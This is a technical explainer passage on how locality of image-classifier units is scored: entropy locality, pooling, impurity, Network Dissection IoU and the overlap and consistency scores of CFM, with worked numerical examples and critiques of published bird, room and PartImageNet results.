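A percentile threshold uses the same cutoffs for every photograph. *Feature Accentuation* (2024), which makes pictures of what units respond to, collects all the values from a unit's maps over a set of images and picks two percentiles. Values below the lower one become 0, values above the upper one become 1, and values in between are scaled linearly from 0 to 1. If the two percentiles are the values 2 and 6, a value of 1 becomes 0, a value of 4 becomes 0.5 and a value of 9 becomes 1. A photograph in which the unit barely responds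 then has little or no map left, which avoids the problem of tiny totals described above. But this may leave many photographs with no map to score, and it treats all values above the upper percentile as equally strong.

A threshold that makes a map look neat may remove areas that the prediction depends on. In an experiment on 30 bird species, Qi and colleagues blacked out the pixels below a chosen fraction of the map's peak, used a program to fill in the gaps, and ran the classifier on the result. With the maps of their five units, a threshold of 1% reduced accuracy only slightly, from 88.0% to 87.6%, but a threshold of 10% reduced it to 77.7% and one of 30% reduced it to 41.0%. So at least some of the fainter pixels mattered to the classifier.

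### Forgiving errors at the borders

Even an accurate map can cross the border of a part by a pixel or two, and the labelled border may be slightly wrong. The usual remedy is *dilation*, which enlarges each mask by a small margin. Pardyl and colleagues dilate part masks with a 3 by 3 filter, which extends each mask by one pixel in every direction.

Dilating a mask by one pixel on each side increases its area by 4% if it is 100 by 100 pixels, but by 44% if it is 10 by 10. Dilation therefore helps small parts most, which is reasonable because blur affects them most. The width of the margin also depends on the grid. On a grid of 28 by 28 cells, a margin of one cell is 8 pixels wide in a photograph of 224 by 224.

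Where two parts touch, however, their enlarged masks overlap. In the six-pixel example, suppose the beak's mask is pixels 1 to 3 and the wing's is pixels 4 to 6. After dilation, the beak covers pixels 1 to 4 and the wing pixels 3 to 6, so their shares are 0.9 and 0.3. These add up to 1.2, which is why Pardyl and colleagues normalise the shares again. This gives 0.75 and 0.25, compared with 0.80 and 0.20 before dilation. Dilation keeps spill onto the background from counting against a map, but it can make the map look less local where parts are next to each other.

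Pardyl and colleagues took both the 90% cutoff and the dilation from the code that Wittenmayer and colleagues used. That group's written definition of the score mentions neither step, so someone who worked only from the written formula would compute a somewhat different score. When Pardyl and colleagues ran their own version on the same units under the original settings, they got an entropy score of 0.333, close enough to the published 0.330 to suggest that they have the steps right.

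Another option is to soften the mask's borders. *Matching-Based Few-Shot Semantic Segmentation Models Are Interpretable by Design* (2025) deals with models that learn to outline an object from a few examples. Its attribution method gives pixels a positive sign inside the example's mask and a negative sign outside, so pixels just beyond the border could get a negative sign even though they helped the prediction. Blurring the mask fixed this but raised the explanations' overall error score from 12.01 to 13.90, because it nearly erased small objects. The method therefore dilates the mask by 15 pixels before blurring it.

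The border can also have its own label. In an analysis of plant images, *Attribution Through the Decoder* separates the core of the plant, the background, and a band extending 6 pixels to either side of the plant's edge. Each pixel is counted once, so the three shares add up to 1, and the band's share is the portion of the map too close to the border to assign to either side. But any part narrower than about 12 pixels has no core, which would rule out most birds' legs and beaks in a small photograph.

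## Computing the entropy score

Once each photograph has a share of the map for every part, the entropy score takes three more steps. Qi and colleagues average each part's share over the photographs of a class, divide the averages by their sum, and take the entropy of the result. If *s*ₖ(*m*) is the share of part *k* in photograph *m*, and there are *M* photographs, then

*a*ₖ = (*s*ₖ(1) + *s*ₖ(2) + … + *s*ₖ(*M*)) ÷ *M*

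*p*ₖ = *a*ₖ ÷ (*a*₁ + *a*₂ + …)

entropy locality = −(*p*₁ ln *p*₁ + *p*₂ ln *p*₂ + …)

The second line is needed because the distance weights for birds and the unlabelled areas in rooms make the total less than 1. The list of bird parts includes context, so there are 16 terms for birds.

Suppose a unit has these shares in three photographs of one species:

| | Beak | Throat | Breast | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
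| Photograph 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.325 |
| Photograph 2 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.802 |
| Photograph 3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.030 |
| Averaged shares | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.802 |

The 2017 score is the number in the bottom right corner, 0.802. It doesn't use the three entropies above it, which average 0.719.

### From a score to a number of parts

A score of 0.802 is easier to interpret when converted to a number of parts. Qi and colleagues describe locality as "roughly measuring the log of the number of parts". If a map lies evenly on *k* parts, its entropy is ln *k*, so the exponential of the entropy is *k*. If the shares are uneven, the exponential gives the *effective number of parts*, which is the number of equally covered parts that would produce the same score. Here that is *e*^0.802, or about 2.2. The map touches three parts, but the effective number is only slightly above two because the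 breast's share is so small.

In the six-pixel example from the previous section, the beak and wing have shares of 0.80 and 0.20 without the distance weight, which gives an entropy of 0.50, or 1.65 parts. With the weight, the shares are 0.917 and 0.083, and the entropy falls to 0.29, or 1.33 parts. The 2017 paper leaves open which divisor to use for the distances, and the other possible choice raises the weighted score from 0.29 to 0.45. Adding that section's 20% of context raises the weighted score from 0.29 to 0.81.

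The effective number of parts also depends on how the attribution outside the main part is distributed. A map with 90% on the beak and 10% on the throat covers 1.38 effective parts. If the same 10% is spread evenly over all 14 other bird parts, the number rises to 1.80, although the beak's share hasn't changed. Since −*p* ln *p* is large relative to *p* when *p* is small, many tiny shares add more entropy than one larger share with the same total.

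Converting a published score into a number of parts also requires the base of its logarithm. Qi and colleagues write only "log". The base can't be 10, because the maximum score for 16 labels would then be 1.20, and their average for birds is 1.97. That average corresponds to 7.2 parts with natural logs and 3.9 with base 2. Natural logs seem more likely, since "log" means the natural log in most numerical software, but the difference is large enough that any new study should state its base.

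Averaging scores over units before converting to a number of parts can give a different result from averaging after converting, though both are legitimate summaries. If one unit scores 0 and another scores ln 4, their mean score is ln 2, which converts to 2 parts. Converting first and then averaging gives (1 + 4) ÷ 2 = 2.5 parts.

### Pooling the photographs or scoring them one at a time

Qi and colleagues *pool* the photographs, meaning they average the shares across photographs before computing the entropy. Computing the entropy of each photograph's shares separately and then averaging the entropies would measure something different.

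In an example with three units and two photographs, the first unit marks the beak in both photographs. The second marks only the beak in the first photograph and only the tail in the second. The third divides its map evenly between the beak and tail in both.

| Unit's map | Per-image entropy, averaged | Pooled entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Beak, then beak | 0 | 0 |
| Beak, then tail | 0 | 0.69 |
| Half beak and half tail, both times | 0.69 | 0.69 |

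The per-image score can't distinguish the unit that always marks the beak from the one that switches between the beak and the tail, because each of their maps covers a single part. The pooled score separates those two, but gives the switching unit the same ln 2 as the unit that covers two parts at once. A high pooled score can therefore reflect poor locality, where maps spread over several parts, or poor consistency, where each map covers one part but not always the same one.

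This could matter for the unit that marked the male downy woodpecker's red spot. Its maps on the females were more spread out, but even a map confined to one small stripe on a female's back would have raised the pooled score, because the maps on the males were on the head.

CUB labels left and right parts separately, which can raise a unit's pooled entropy even when the unit marks only one kind of part. If a unit marks the visible eye on birds photographed from the side, and half the photographs show the left side, its per-image entropy is 0 but its pooled entropy is ln 2.

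### Why pooling never lowers the score

In the table of three photographs, the pooled score (0.802) is higher than the average of the separate scores (0.719). A pooled score is never lower than the average of the separate scores if each photograph's shares add up to 1 and all photographs have the same weight.

The proof treats each part separately. A part with share *x* contributes *f*(*x*) = −*x* ln *x* to the entropy. The second derivative of *f* is −1/*x*, which is negative for every positive share, so *f* is *concave* (its curve bends downwards everywhere). By Jensen's inequality, the value of a concave function at an average is at least as large as the average of its values. For the breast in the table, with shares of 0, 0.1 and 0.2, the value at the average share is *f*(0.1) = 0.230, while the average of *f*(0), *f*(0.1) and *f*(0.2) is 0.184.

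The same inequality holds for the beak and the throat. Adding it up over all parts gives the entropy of the averaged shares on one side and the average of the entropies on the other:

pooled entropy ≥ average per-image entropy

The two sides are equal only if every part has the same share in every photograph. The gap between them therefore measures how much the shares change from one photograph to the next, so the pooled score splits neatly into two terms:

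pooled entropy = average per-image entropy + variation between photographs

The terms are 0 and 0.69 for the unit that jumps from beak to tail, and 0.69 and 0 for the unit that always covers both. The information needed to tell these units apart is therefore available before pooling, and reporting both terms takes almost no work.

The gap is zero for a single photograph and can't exceed ln *M*, where *M* is the number of photographs. As photographs are added at random, the expected pooled score rises or stays level, because the shares have more chances to differ. A unit scored on 8 photographs will tend to look more local than the same unit scored on 60, so it's best to compare pooled scores computed from equal numbers of photographs.

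The 2017 procedure for birds does not quite meet the conditions of the proof. It averages the shares after the distance weighting, so a photograph whose map has lost most of its mass counts for less. For example, 0.9 of the map might survive the weighting in one photograph, all on the beak, and 0.1 in the other, divided evenly between beak and wing. The pooled shares are then 0.95 and 0.05, with an entropy of 0.20. The separate entropies are 0 and 0.69, which average 0.35, so pooling lowers the score. The inequality still holds if the per-image average uses the same weights, 0.9 and 0.1, because that average is 0.07. Renormalising each photograph's shares before averaging gives the clean split into two terms.

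### Pureness and impurity

Both of the later entropy scores work one photograph at a time, so neither penalises a unit for moving between parts.

Pham and colleagues call theirs *pureness*. They used it for CAVE, a classifier that represents each kind of object as a 3D volume and builds on an earlier model called NOVUM. For one unit and one photograph, the formula is

pureness = −(*q*₁ ln *q*₁ + *q*₂ ln *q*₂ + …), where *q*ₖ = (positive mass on part *k*) ÷ (positive mass of the whole map)

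Despite the name, the score is an entropy, so a purer unit has a lower value. Because the background counts only in the total, the *q*'s usually add up to less than 1. When they do, the score is not strictly the entropy of a probability distribution, and its exponential is not an effective number of parts.

The *impurity* of Wittenmayer and colleagues gives the background a term. They compute

*H* = −(*p*₁ ln *p*₁ + *p*₂ ln *p*₂ + … + *p*_bg ln *p*_bg)

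for each photograph in which the unit is active, where each *p* is a label's fraction of the unit's total activation and *p*_bg is the background's. They average *H* over those photographs to get one number per unit, then average over units. Units that are active in fewer than 5 PartImageNet photographs, or fewer than 20 from COCO-Stuff, don't count. Every remaining unit has equal weight in the final average, whether it is active in 5 photographs or 5,000. Pardyl and colleagues specify natural logs in their implementation, so the published PartImageNet figure of 0.330 converts to 1.39 labels, with background counted as a label.

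On PartImageNet, impurity almost has to be computed separately for each photograph, because each animal category has its own label for the head. A unit whose attribution map covers only the head of every animal then has an impurity of 0. Pooling equal numbers of photographs from the six animal categories would give the same unit an impurity of ln 6, or 1.79, as if it covered six different parts.

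The treatment of background affects the score more than is apparent from the formulas. The table below gives the score for two maps in the same photograph. Both have four times as much mass on the beak as on the wing, but the first has 60% of its mass on those two parts and the second has 10%, with the rest on the background.

| Score | 60% on the parts | 10% on the parts |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 score for objects (background dropped, shares renormalised) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
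| Pureness | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| Impurity | 0.97 | 0.38 |

Lower scores are better, so the second map does better on both pureness and impurity, even though nine-tenths of it lies outside the bird. Its impurity is low because the background counts as the "one part" that the map covers. Its pureness is low because −*q* ln *q* peaks at a share of about 0.37 and falls to zero as *q* approaches 0 or 1. A completely flat map would also get the scores in the last column if the beak and wing were the only labelled parts and took up 8% and 2% of the photograph. The 2017 formula doesn't reveal the problem either, since it gives both maps the same score.

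Each of the three scores therefore needs a companion number, namely the share of the map that lies on any labelled part.

### The range of the score

Entropy locality is 0 when all the mass is on one label. Its maximum is ln *K*, where *K* is the number of labels, and a unit reaches it only when every label has the same mass. With CUB's 15 parts and context, the maximum is ln 16, or 2.77. With the seven merged bird regions and context, it is ln 8, or 2.08. With 200 object labels, it would be 5.30. Qi and colleagues say their scores were higher for rooms than for birds because ADE20K has hundreds of labels.

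Dividing the entropy by ln *K* puts every score between 0 and 1, but it doesn't make scores from label lists of different lengths comparable. A unit that covers two parts equally scores 0.25 with 16 labels and 0.33 with 8, while its effective number of parts is 2 in both cases. The effective number is therefore the better choice if the extra labels are for regions the unit's map never covers.

If the extra labels subdivide a part that the unit does cover, neither conversion helps. Suppose a map has 40% of its mass on the breast and 60% on the head, spread evenly over the beak, crown, forehead and throat. With a single label for the head, the entropy is 0.67, or about 2 parts. Splitting the head into its four labels adds the head's share times the entropy inside the head, which is 0.6 × ln 4 = 0.83. The new score is 1.50, or 4.5 parts, for exactly the same map. The general rule is

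entropy with fine labels = entropy with merged labels + sum over merged parts of (share × entropy inside the part)

The last term is never negative, so merging labels can only lower the score or leave it unchanged. Choosing a shorter list of labels can therefore improve the score, which is a good reason to fix the list in advance and compare units only under the same list.

When impurity is computed per image, its maximum depends on the number of labels in the photograph. PartImageNet has 40 part labels, or 41 with background, which would allow a maximum of ln 41, or 3.71. But each photograph shows one object with at most five kinds of part, plus background, so its impurity can't exceed ln 6, or 1.79. For a snake, which has only a head and a body, the maximum is ln 3, or 1.10. A unit that responds mainly to snakes will tend to have a lower impurity than one that responds to birds, even if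 their maps are equally vague. Comparing units within a category avoids this problem.

### Neighbouring and distant parts

Entropy depends only on the sizes of the shares, not on which parts they belong to. A map split evenly between the crown and the forehead gets ln 2, and so does a map split evenly between the crown and the tail. The first is probably one blob lying across a border, and a viewer might well say that the unit covers a single place. The second has two separate spots at opposite ends of the bird.

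This matters most for small parts that lie close together. Qi and colleagues point out that a unit's map will often cover more than one small part just because it is blurred. A score of ln 2 for two parts of a bird's head may therefore reflect only the blur, but blur is very unlikely to explain the same score for the crown and tail, which are far apart.

A simple way to separate these cases is to compute the average distance between two points drawn at random from the map, after moving each to the keypoint of its part. If the crown and forehead are 20 pixels apart, an even split between them gives an average of 10 pixels, because half of the draws put both points on the same part. If the crown and tail are 200 pixels apart, an even split gives an average of 100 pixels. Dividing the average by the length of the bird would make it comparable across photographs.

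## Reading the first results on birds and rooms

Qi and colleagues first used the entropy score to compare several ways of reducing a layer of a trained classifier to a handful of units. The bird classifier was VGG19, a convolutional network fine-tuned on the 200 species in CUB, and the room classifier was VGG16, a slightly smaller network fine-tuned on Places365. They trained a separate five-unit add-on for each species and for each of ten kinds of room. When they tried more than five units, the extra ones contributed nothing to the prediction.

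### How the five units are trained

The easiest way for five units to reproduce a class score is for one of them to copy it. The copy is perfectly accurate, but its heat map is the map for the whole prediction, which doesn't separate the bird's features. A plain network trained only to match the class score came close to copying it this way. In the examples Qi and colleagues show, most of its units had nearly identical maps, and only one or two units contributed positively.

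Their own method, the *sparse reconstruction autoencoder* (SRAE), adds two requirements. First, a second network must be able to rebuild some of the layer's original 4,096 units from the five new ones. A copy of the class score contains too little information for that. But rebuilding all 4,096 would fill the five units with information unrelated to the species, so the penalty for each original unit is ln(1 + *q* × error), where *q* is a positive constant. This penalty rises more slowly as the error grows. With *q* = 1, an error of 1 on each of two units gives a total penalty of 2 ln 2, or 1.39, while an error of 2 on one unit and 0 on the other gives ln 3, or 1.10. Training therefore tends to rebuild some units well and leave others poorly rebuilt.

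The second requirement, called the pull-away term, penalises pairs of new units whose activations rise and fall together across the training photographs.

Neither requirement uses part labels or the entropy score, so any improvement in locality is a by-product of training. The score is therefore a fairer test than it would be if SRAE had been trained to lower it.

### The bird results

Qi and colleagues compared SRAE with four other methods. The first was the plain network. The second was an ordinary autoencoder that had to match the class score and rebuild all 4,096 units equally. The third only had to rebuild the units. The fourth was Lasso, a statistical method that selects a few of the original units. The researchers also scored the original units and the map of the class output.

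| Maps scored | Entropy locality | Effective parts, natural logs | Effective parts, base 2 | Predictions unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRAE | 1.971 | 7.2 | 3.9 | 99.99% |
| Plain network | 2.436 | 11.4 | 5.4 | 100.0% |
| Autoencoder matching the class score | 2.200 | 9.0 | 4.6 | 99.98% |
| Lasso | 2.108 | 8.2 | 4.3 | 71.53% |
| Reconstruction only | 2.123 | 8.4 | 4.4 | 69.28% |
| Original 4,096 units | 1.969 | 7.2 | 3.9 | – |
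| Class output | 2.566 | 13.0 | 5.9 | – |

The last column is a measure of faithfulness. It gives the percentage of test photographs that get the same label when the add-on's score replaces the classifier's own score for that species. (Whether the heat maps mark the right pixels is a separate matter, which Qi and colleagues tested by masking photographs.)

Only the first three methods reproduce the classifier well, so they make the fairest comparison. Among them, SRAE is clearly the most local. The plain network's score of 2.436 is close to the class output's 2.566, which would be expected if many of its units were near-copies of the class score. Adding ordinary reconstruction lowers the score to 2.200, and SRAE lowers it to 1.971. If the ordinary autoencoder had no pull-away term, some of the drop from 2.200 to 1.971 may come from SRAE's use of that term rather than from its selective reconstruction.

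Lasso and the reconstruction-only method also have better locality than the plain network, but they change the prediction for more than a quarter of the photographs. Even when it selected 232 units, Lasso had an average error of 1.03 on the class score in a test on 30 species, while SRAE's error with five units was 0.17 over all species.

The final 2021 version of the paper by Qi and colleagues has the same formula as their 2018 revision and the same locality values to four decimal places, but it adds warnings about how to read those values.

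One of those warnings helps identify the base of the logarithm, which the paper doesn't state. In the final version, Qi and colleagues write that heat maps usually capture all six parts of a bird's small head together. A map spread evenly over six parts would score 2.58 in base 2, above every score in the table, including the class output's, but 1.79 in natural logs, below all of them. Uneven maps score lower, so the remark could still fit base 2, but it fits natural logs more easily.

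### A unit for the whole head

CUB has seven labels on or next to the head, counting the nape. A unit that covered all seven evenly and nothing else would score ln 7, or 1.95. Many photographs show only one eye. If every photograph did, half of them showing the left eye and half the right, a unit that covered the visible head evenly would have a pooled score of 1.91. Both scores are close to SRAE's 1.971, so the best results in the table are about what one would get if every unit marked only the bird's head, which most people would call good locality.

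Units that are much less tidy can get nearly the same score. The table below compares the head unit with two others, first with all 16 labels and then with the seven head labels merged into one.

| Unit's map | 16 labels | Head merged |
|---|---|---|
| Even over the seven head labels | 1.95 | 0 |
| 53% on the beak, the rest even over the other 15 labels | 1.96 | 1.21 |
| Even over beak, belly, tail, both wings and both legs | 1.95 | 1.95 |

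Merging the head labels separates the three units completely. Doing the same for the real units would require each unit's part shares, which the published averages don't include. The averages also don't include the score of a flat or random map, so it's hard to tell how much better than chance 1.971 is.

There is some evidence that several of a species' five units responded to the same place. Qi and colleagues measured how strongly the units' maps correlate. Their figure for SRAE is what five maps would give if every pair had a correlation of about 0.41, and the plain network's figure corresponds to about 0.52. Several units responding to the bird's head would produce this kind of overlap, but so would blurred maps of different parts.

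The average also gives all five units equal weight, although some of them hardly affect the prediction. *Interactive Naming for Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (Hamidi-Haines, Qi and colleagues, 2018) reports how many units it took to reach 90% of the positive part of the class score for 12 of the bird species. The count averaged 1.2 units per photograph for the northern fulmar and 2.9 for the green jay, with the other species in between.

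An average near 1.97 could come from two important units that score 1.2 and three unimportant ones that score 2.5, or from two important units that score 2.5 and three unimportant ones that score about 1.6. The maps would be much more useful to a reader in the first case, because the important units' maps would cover about 3 parts each instead of 12. Weighting each unit's score by its contribution to the prediction would distinguish the two cases.

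Hamidi-Haines and colleagues also asked five people to group the maps of the important units and name the groups. The participants recognised a visual concept in a large fraction of the maps and agreed with one another to a significant extent. This suggests that many of the units were usable despite their apparently high scores. But people could give one unit's maps different names in different photographs, so a recognisable map doesn't necessarily mean the unit covers the same part every time.

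### Why the scores were not lower

Qi and colleagues first offer blur as an explanation. Blur probably raises all the bird scores, but it's a weak explanation for the differences between methods, because the methods all used the same way of making maps, classifier and labels.

Qi and colleagues' second explanation is that the layer's own units already mix several parts. SRAE's average of 1.971 is almost the same as the original 4,096 units' average of 1.969, and they conclude that their result is close to the limit of what this layer allows.

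How excitation backpropagation works gives some support for this. It passes a new unit's credit down through the original units, so before the contrastive subtraction, the new unit's map is a weighted average of theirs. Entropy is concave, so in any one photograph the combined map's entropy is at least as high as the average of the original units' entropies, taken with the same weights. A new unit's map can therefore have lower entropy than the original units' average only if the unit draws mainly on original units that are more local than average, or if the contrastive subtraction sharpens the map.

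But a new unit could score below the original units' average of 1.969 if it drew mainly on those of the 4,096 that score below it. This may be difficult, because the original units most useful to Lasso for predicting a species seem to be less local than the layer as a whole. In the test on 30 species, Lasso selected about eight original units per species at the setting used in the table. The units it selected over all 200 species average 2.108.

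Qi and colleagues planned to try earlier layers, where units respond to smaller areas. In the final version, they report that add-ons attached to VGG19's convolutional blocks did not reproduce the class scores well. The average error on test photographs was 3.95 at the last block and 10.88 at the first, for class scores that usually lie between 0 and 50. They concluded that such add-ons no longer explain the classifier. This left open whether an earlier layer could provide units that are both more local and faithful.

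A third explanation is that birds of one species can look different from each other, which is unrelated to blur. The downy woodpecker unit, for example, marked a red spot on males and stripes on females. Suppose half of the photographs show males, with the whole map on the nape, and half show females, with the map spread evenly over the nape, crown, back and both wings. The males alone would score 0 and the females alone 1.61, or five parts. Pooling them would give 1.23, or 3.4 parts, which matches neither group.

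Scoring the sexes separately would make such a unit easy to find. Males and females also have different plumage in many other bird species, so the same effect may have raised the scores of other classes. Qi and colleagues guessed that training put several features into one unit because there were only five, and they may well be right. But adding a sixth might not help, because extra units contributed nothing in their tests.

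### The room results

On rooms, the methods are almost tied:

| Maps scored | Entropy locality | Effective objects, natural logs | Predictions unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRAE | 2.721 | 15.2 | 94.79% |
| Lasso | 2.728 | 15.3 | 88.55% |
| Class output | 2.759 | 15.8 | – |
| Reconstruction only | 2.763 | 15.8 | 88.42% |
| Plain network | 2.776 | 16.0 | 94.86% |
| Autoencoder matching the class score | 2.782 | 16.1 | 93.29% |

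SRAE is again the best of the add-ons, but the gap between the first and last rows is less than one effective object, and in base 2 it would be only about 0.3. The class output, which had the worst score on birds, scores better than three of the methods on rooms.

These gaps may be too small to mean anything. The room averages for the five-unit methods cover only 50 units, and Qi and colleagues do not report how much the scores vary. If single units typically differed from the average by 0.3, an average over 50 units would be uncertain by about 0.04, which is as large as the gap between SRAE and the class output. With the same variation, an average over the 1,000 bird units would be uncertain by only about 0.01, so the bird result is much more secure.

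In their 2018 revision, Qi and colleagues called the room results similar to the bird results. They dropped that comparison from the final version but still concluded that SRAE works well on rooms. The table supports this conclusion for faithfulness, where SRAE nearly matches the plain network, but gives little support on locality.

The long list of object labels also raises the room scores. In the final version, Qi and colleagues report 173 labels, with around 15 for the various objects on a bed. A unit whose map covered the bed and was spread evenly over 15 labels would score ln 15, or 2.71, almost exactly SRAE's average. One of SRAE's bedroom units did mark the bed in their examples. Even if it marked the bed perfectly in every photograph, its score could still look poor.

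The kitchen examples are harder to reconcile with the averages. One SRAE unit marked lamps throughout, while the class output's map marked different objects in different photographs. Pooling should raise the class output's score for this, yet its average over the ten kinds of room is only 0.038 higher than SRAE's. Either the published examples are clearer than most, or the blur and the overlapping labels raise every score so much that the difference barely shows.

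Because of these problems, Qi and colleagues recommend using the score "more in a relative sense", to compare methods rather than count parts. That works reasonably well for the birds, where SRAE scores far ahead of the other faithful methods under the same labels. On rooms, the scores are too close to choose a method even by relative comparison.

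## Scoring by overlap between units and parts

Unlike entropy, IoU depends on how much of a part the map fills. Several scores use IoU to match units with labelled parts, and they differ mainly in whether each unit is matched to its best part or each part to its best unit.

### Network Dissection

Network Dissection dates from 2017 and looks for the best label for each unit. Zhou and colleagues score a unit as follows:

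1. Run every image in Broden through the network and collect the unit's activation at every position.
2. Set the unit's threshold so that only 0.5% of these activations exceed it.
3. Enlarge each activation map to the size of the labels and keep only the places above the threshold.
4. For each of Broden's 1,197 labels, add up the area that the unit's region and the label share over all images, and divide by the total area they cover together.
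5. Name the unit after the label with the highest IoU, provided that this IoU is above 0.04.

Step 4 uses only images with at least one label of the same category, so a unit's score does not drop if it marks a wheel in an image where no one labelled parts.

Because step 4 adds up the areas before dividing, large objects count for more than small ones. Suppose a unit covers a wheel of 10,000 pixels perfectly in one photograph and misses a wheel of 100 pixels in another. Its IoU over the two is 10,000/10,100, or 0.99, while the average of the two separate IoUs is 0.5. Adding up the areas also lowers the IoU of a unit that marks wheels in some photographs and headlights in others, so this IoU, like pooled entropy, depends on consistency as well as locality.

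An IoU cutoff of 0.04 is well above chance. If a label covers 1% of the pixels, a unit whose region was placed at random would have an IoU of about 0.003 with that label.

The best possible IoU is also far below 1 for many labels, because every unit's region takes up about 0.5% of the dataset, whatever the unit detects. A perfect detector gets at most 0.5 for a label that covers 1% of the pixels, and at most 0.1 for one that covers 5%. No unit can reach the cutoff for a label that covers more than 12.5%. Every pixel in Broden has one of 11 colour names, so the average colour covers about 9% of the pixels, which limits a perfect detector to about 0.055. Zhou and colleagues report that other cutoffs change how many units count as detectors but not how the networks rank.

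A unit can have a low IoU without being spread out. It may mark only a small piece of a large object, or its map may be too coarse to follow the outline. Zhou and colleagues also warn that a unit will score badly if it detects something that Broden has no label for, even if people would recognise it at once.

Alternatively, the unit may respond to several patterns. In *Neural Network Interpretation via Fine-Grained Textual Summarization*, Guo, Anderson and colleagues (2019) give the example of a filter that responds to both blue heads and black heads. It could match the label "head" very well, but if blue heads and black heads had separate labels covering equal areas, its IoU with either could be at most 0.5.

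To check the names, Zhou and colleagues showed people 15 images with a unit's region highlighted and asked whether a phrase described most of the regions. They used only units that people had been able to interpret. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, raters accepted Network Dissection's names in 71% of votes and names written by people in 91%. In the first layer, where most units respond to colours and textures, the figures were 37% and 82%. Some disagreements were about how to describe the same thing. For example, Network Dissection named one unit "crosswalk", while people called it "horizontal lines".

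Zhou and colleagues score a whole layer by counting the labels that have at least one detector. Twenty dog detectors add only one to the score, and units below the cutoff do not lower it. The score measures how many concepts the layer can detect, but not what fraction of its units are local.

### From Pham to CFM

*INSIGHT* (Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues, 2026), the first version of the paper now called *CFM*, uses two IoU scores that start from the parts. It adapts both from the scores that Pham and colleagues used for CAVE.

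Pham and colleagues preferred IoU to the share of a map that falls on a part, because IoU also depends on how much of the part the map covers. But IoU treats strong and faint pixels alike, so they added a second score, *local coverage*:

local coverage = (map mass on the part + area shared by the unit's region and the part) ÷ (total map mass + area of the part)

The unit from the first section has a region of 30 pixels, which overlaps 20 of the beak's 40. If the map has a value of 1 on those 20 pixels and 0.2 on the other 10, the IoU is still 0.4, but the local coverage is (20 + 20) ÷ (22 + 40), or 0.65.

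This formula adds map mass to pixel counts, so the result depends on the scale of the map. Dividing the same map by its total lowers local coverage to 0.51, nearly the fraction of the beak that the unit covers. Multiplying the original map by 100 raises local coverage to 0.90, nearly the share of the map that lies on the beak. Local coverage values are therefore comparable only between maps on the same scale.

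Wittenmayer and colleagues kept the IoU, dropped local coverage, and used a new consistency score that requires only part masks. Pham and colleagues had measured consistency by projecting each map onto a 3D model of the object.

### Overlap locality and consistency

The paper's first score, "locality", is called *overlap locality* here to distinguish it from the entropy score. For each labelled part in each photograph, we take the highest IoU between the part's mask and any unit's active region. Overlap locality is the average of these values over photographs and parts. The unit with the highest IoU for heads can differ from one photograph to the next.

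*Consistency* reverses the order of the two operations. For each part and each unit, it first averages the IoU over the photographs in which the part is present and the unit is active. It then takes the highest of these averages for each part and averages the results over the parts. A single unit therefore has to represent the head in all of its photographs.

The table shows the IoU of three units with the head in three photographs.

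| | Photograph 1 | Photograph 2 | Photograph 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit A | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.33 |
| Unit B | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.30 |
| Unit C | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.40 |
| Best unit | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.63 |

For the head, overlap locality is 0.63 and consistency is 0.40, the score of unit C. If every unit is active in every photograph, consistency cannot exceed overlap locality, because no single unit can score higher than the best unit in each photograph.

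The formula leaves out photographs in which a unit is completely inactive. If unit A were inactive in photographs 2 and 3, its average would be 0.8, and consistency for the head would double to 0.8, although A would mark the head in only one of the three photographs. The formula doesn't require a minimum number of photographs, so a unit that is active in a single photograph can determine the score for a part. Impurity, the third score in the paper, does have such a minimum.

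The main text of *INSIGHT* describes both scores as finding the best part for each unit, but the formulas in the appendix find the best unit for each part. A reader who sees only the main text could easily conclude that a high value means most units are local.

### Why a dictionary of diffuse units can score well

Suppose every photograph shows an animal with four visible parts of equal size, and we are comparing two dictionaries of 1,000 units each. In the first, four units each cover 80% of one part and nothing else, and the other 996 each cover the whole animal. In the second, every unit covers 10% of one part and nothing else.

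| Dictionary | Overlap locality | Average entropy per unit |
|---|---|---|
| 4 local units and 996 diffuse ones | 0.80 | 1.38 |
| 1,000 units on a tenth of a part each | 0.10 | 0 |

The first dictionary has far higher overlap locality, which is better, but also far higher entropy, which is worse. Its 996 diffuse units have an IoU of only 0.25 with each part, so they are never the best match for any part and don't affect overlap locality. However, each has an entropy of ln 4, or 1.39, and together they account for almost all of the average entropy.

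High overlap locality means that, for most parts, some unit in the dictionary matches the part well in a given photograph. Low average entropy means that a randomly chosen unit usually covers only one part, which is necessary for naming all the units in a dictionary. Consistency is more useful than either for finding one unit that marks beaks, because the same unit has to work in many photographs.

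Adding units can never lower overlap locality, because the score uses the highest IoU with each part. Useless units can raise it by chance. If their IoUs with a part were independent and followed an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.02, the best of 100 units would average 0.10 and the best of 10,000 would average 0.20. This effect depends on how many units are active in each photograph, because inactive units can't overlap anything.

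### CFM's published results

Wittenmayer and colleagues compared CFM with four other ways of getting units from an image model. PatchSAE, like CFM, is a sparse autoencoder that works on patches. SALF-CBM produces maps for a list of concepts chosen in advance. DN-CBM and MSAE are sparse autoencoders that describe the whole image and have no maps, so the researchers made maps for them with layer-wise relevance propagation, a backward method broadly similar to excitation backpropagation. The table gives the IoU scores as percentages, with PartImageNet first and COCO-Stuff second.

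| Method | Overlap locality | Consistency | Impurity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFM | 44.3 / 44.5 | 15.3 / 13.1 | 0.333 / 0.539 |
| PatchSAE | 32.2 / 34.6 | 13.1 / 12.7 | 0.353 / 0.663 |
| MSAE | 20.9 / 20.0 | 10.6 / 7.9 | 0.833 / 1.198 |
| DN-CBM | 18.7 / 17.9 | 9.3 / 5.7 | 0.761 / 1.235 |
| SALF-CBM | 16.4 / 19.5 | 9.9 / 6.7 | 0.841 / 1.143 |

(The impurity of 0.333 differs slightly from the 0.330 quoted in earlier sections, but not by enough to affect any comparison.)

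CFM is best in every column, but its lead over PatchSAE depends heavily on the score. On PartImageNet, it leads by 12.1 points on overlap locality, 2.2 points on consistency and only 0.020 on impurity. So CFM is much more likely to have a unit that matches a given part, but the two methods' units are about equally concentrated on average.

The comparison with DN-CBM and MSAE is weaker evidence about the units themselves. The maps for those two come from a different method, and the IoU of such a map also depends on the threshold that turns it into a region. A poor score could result from the unit, the backward method or the threshold.

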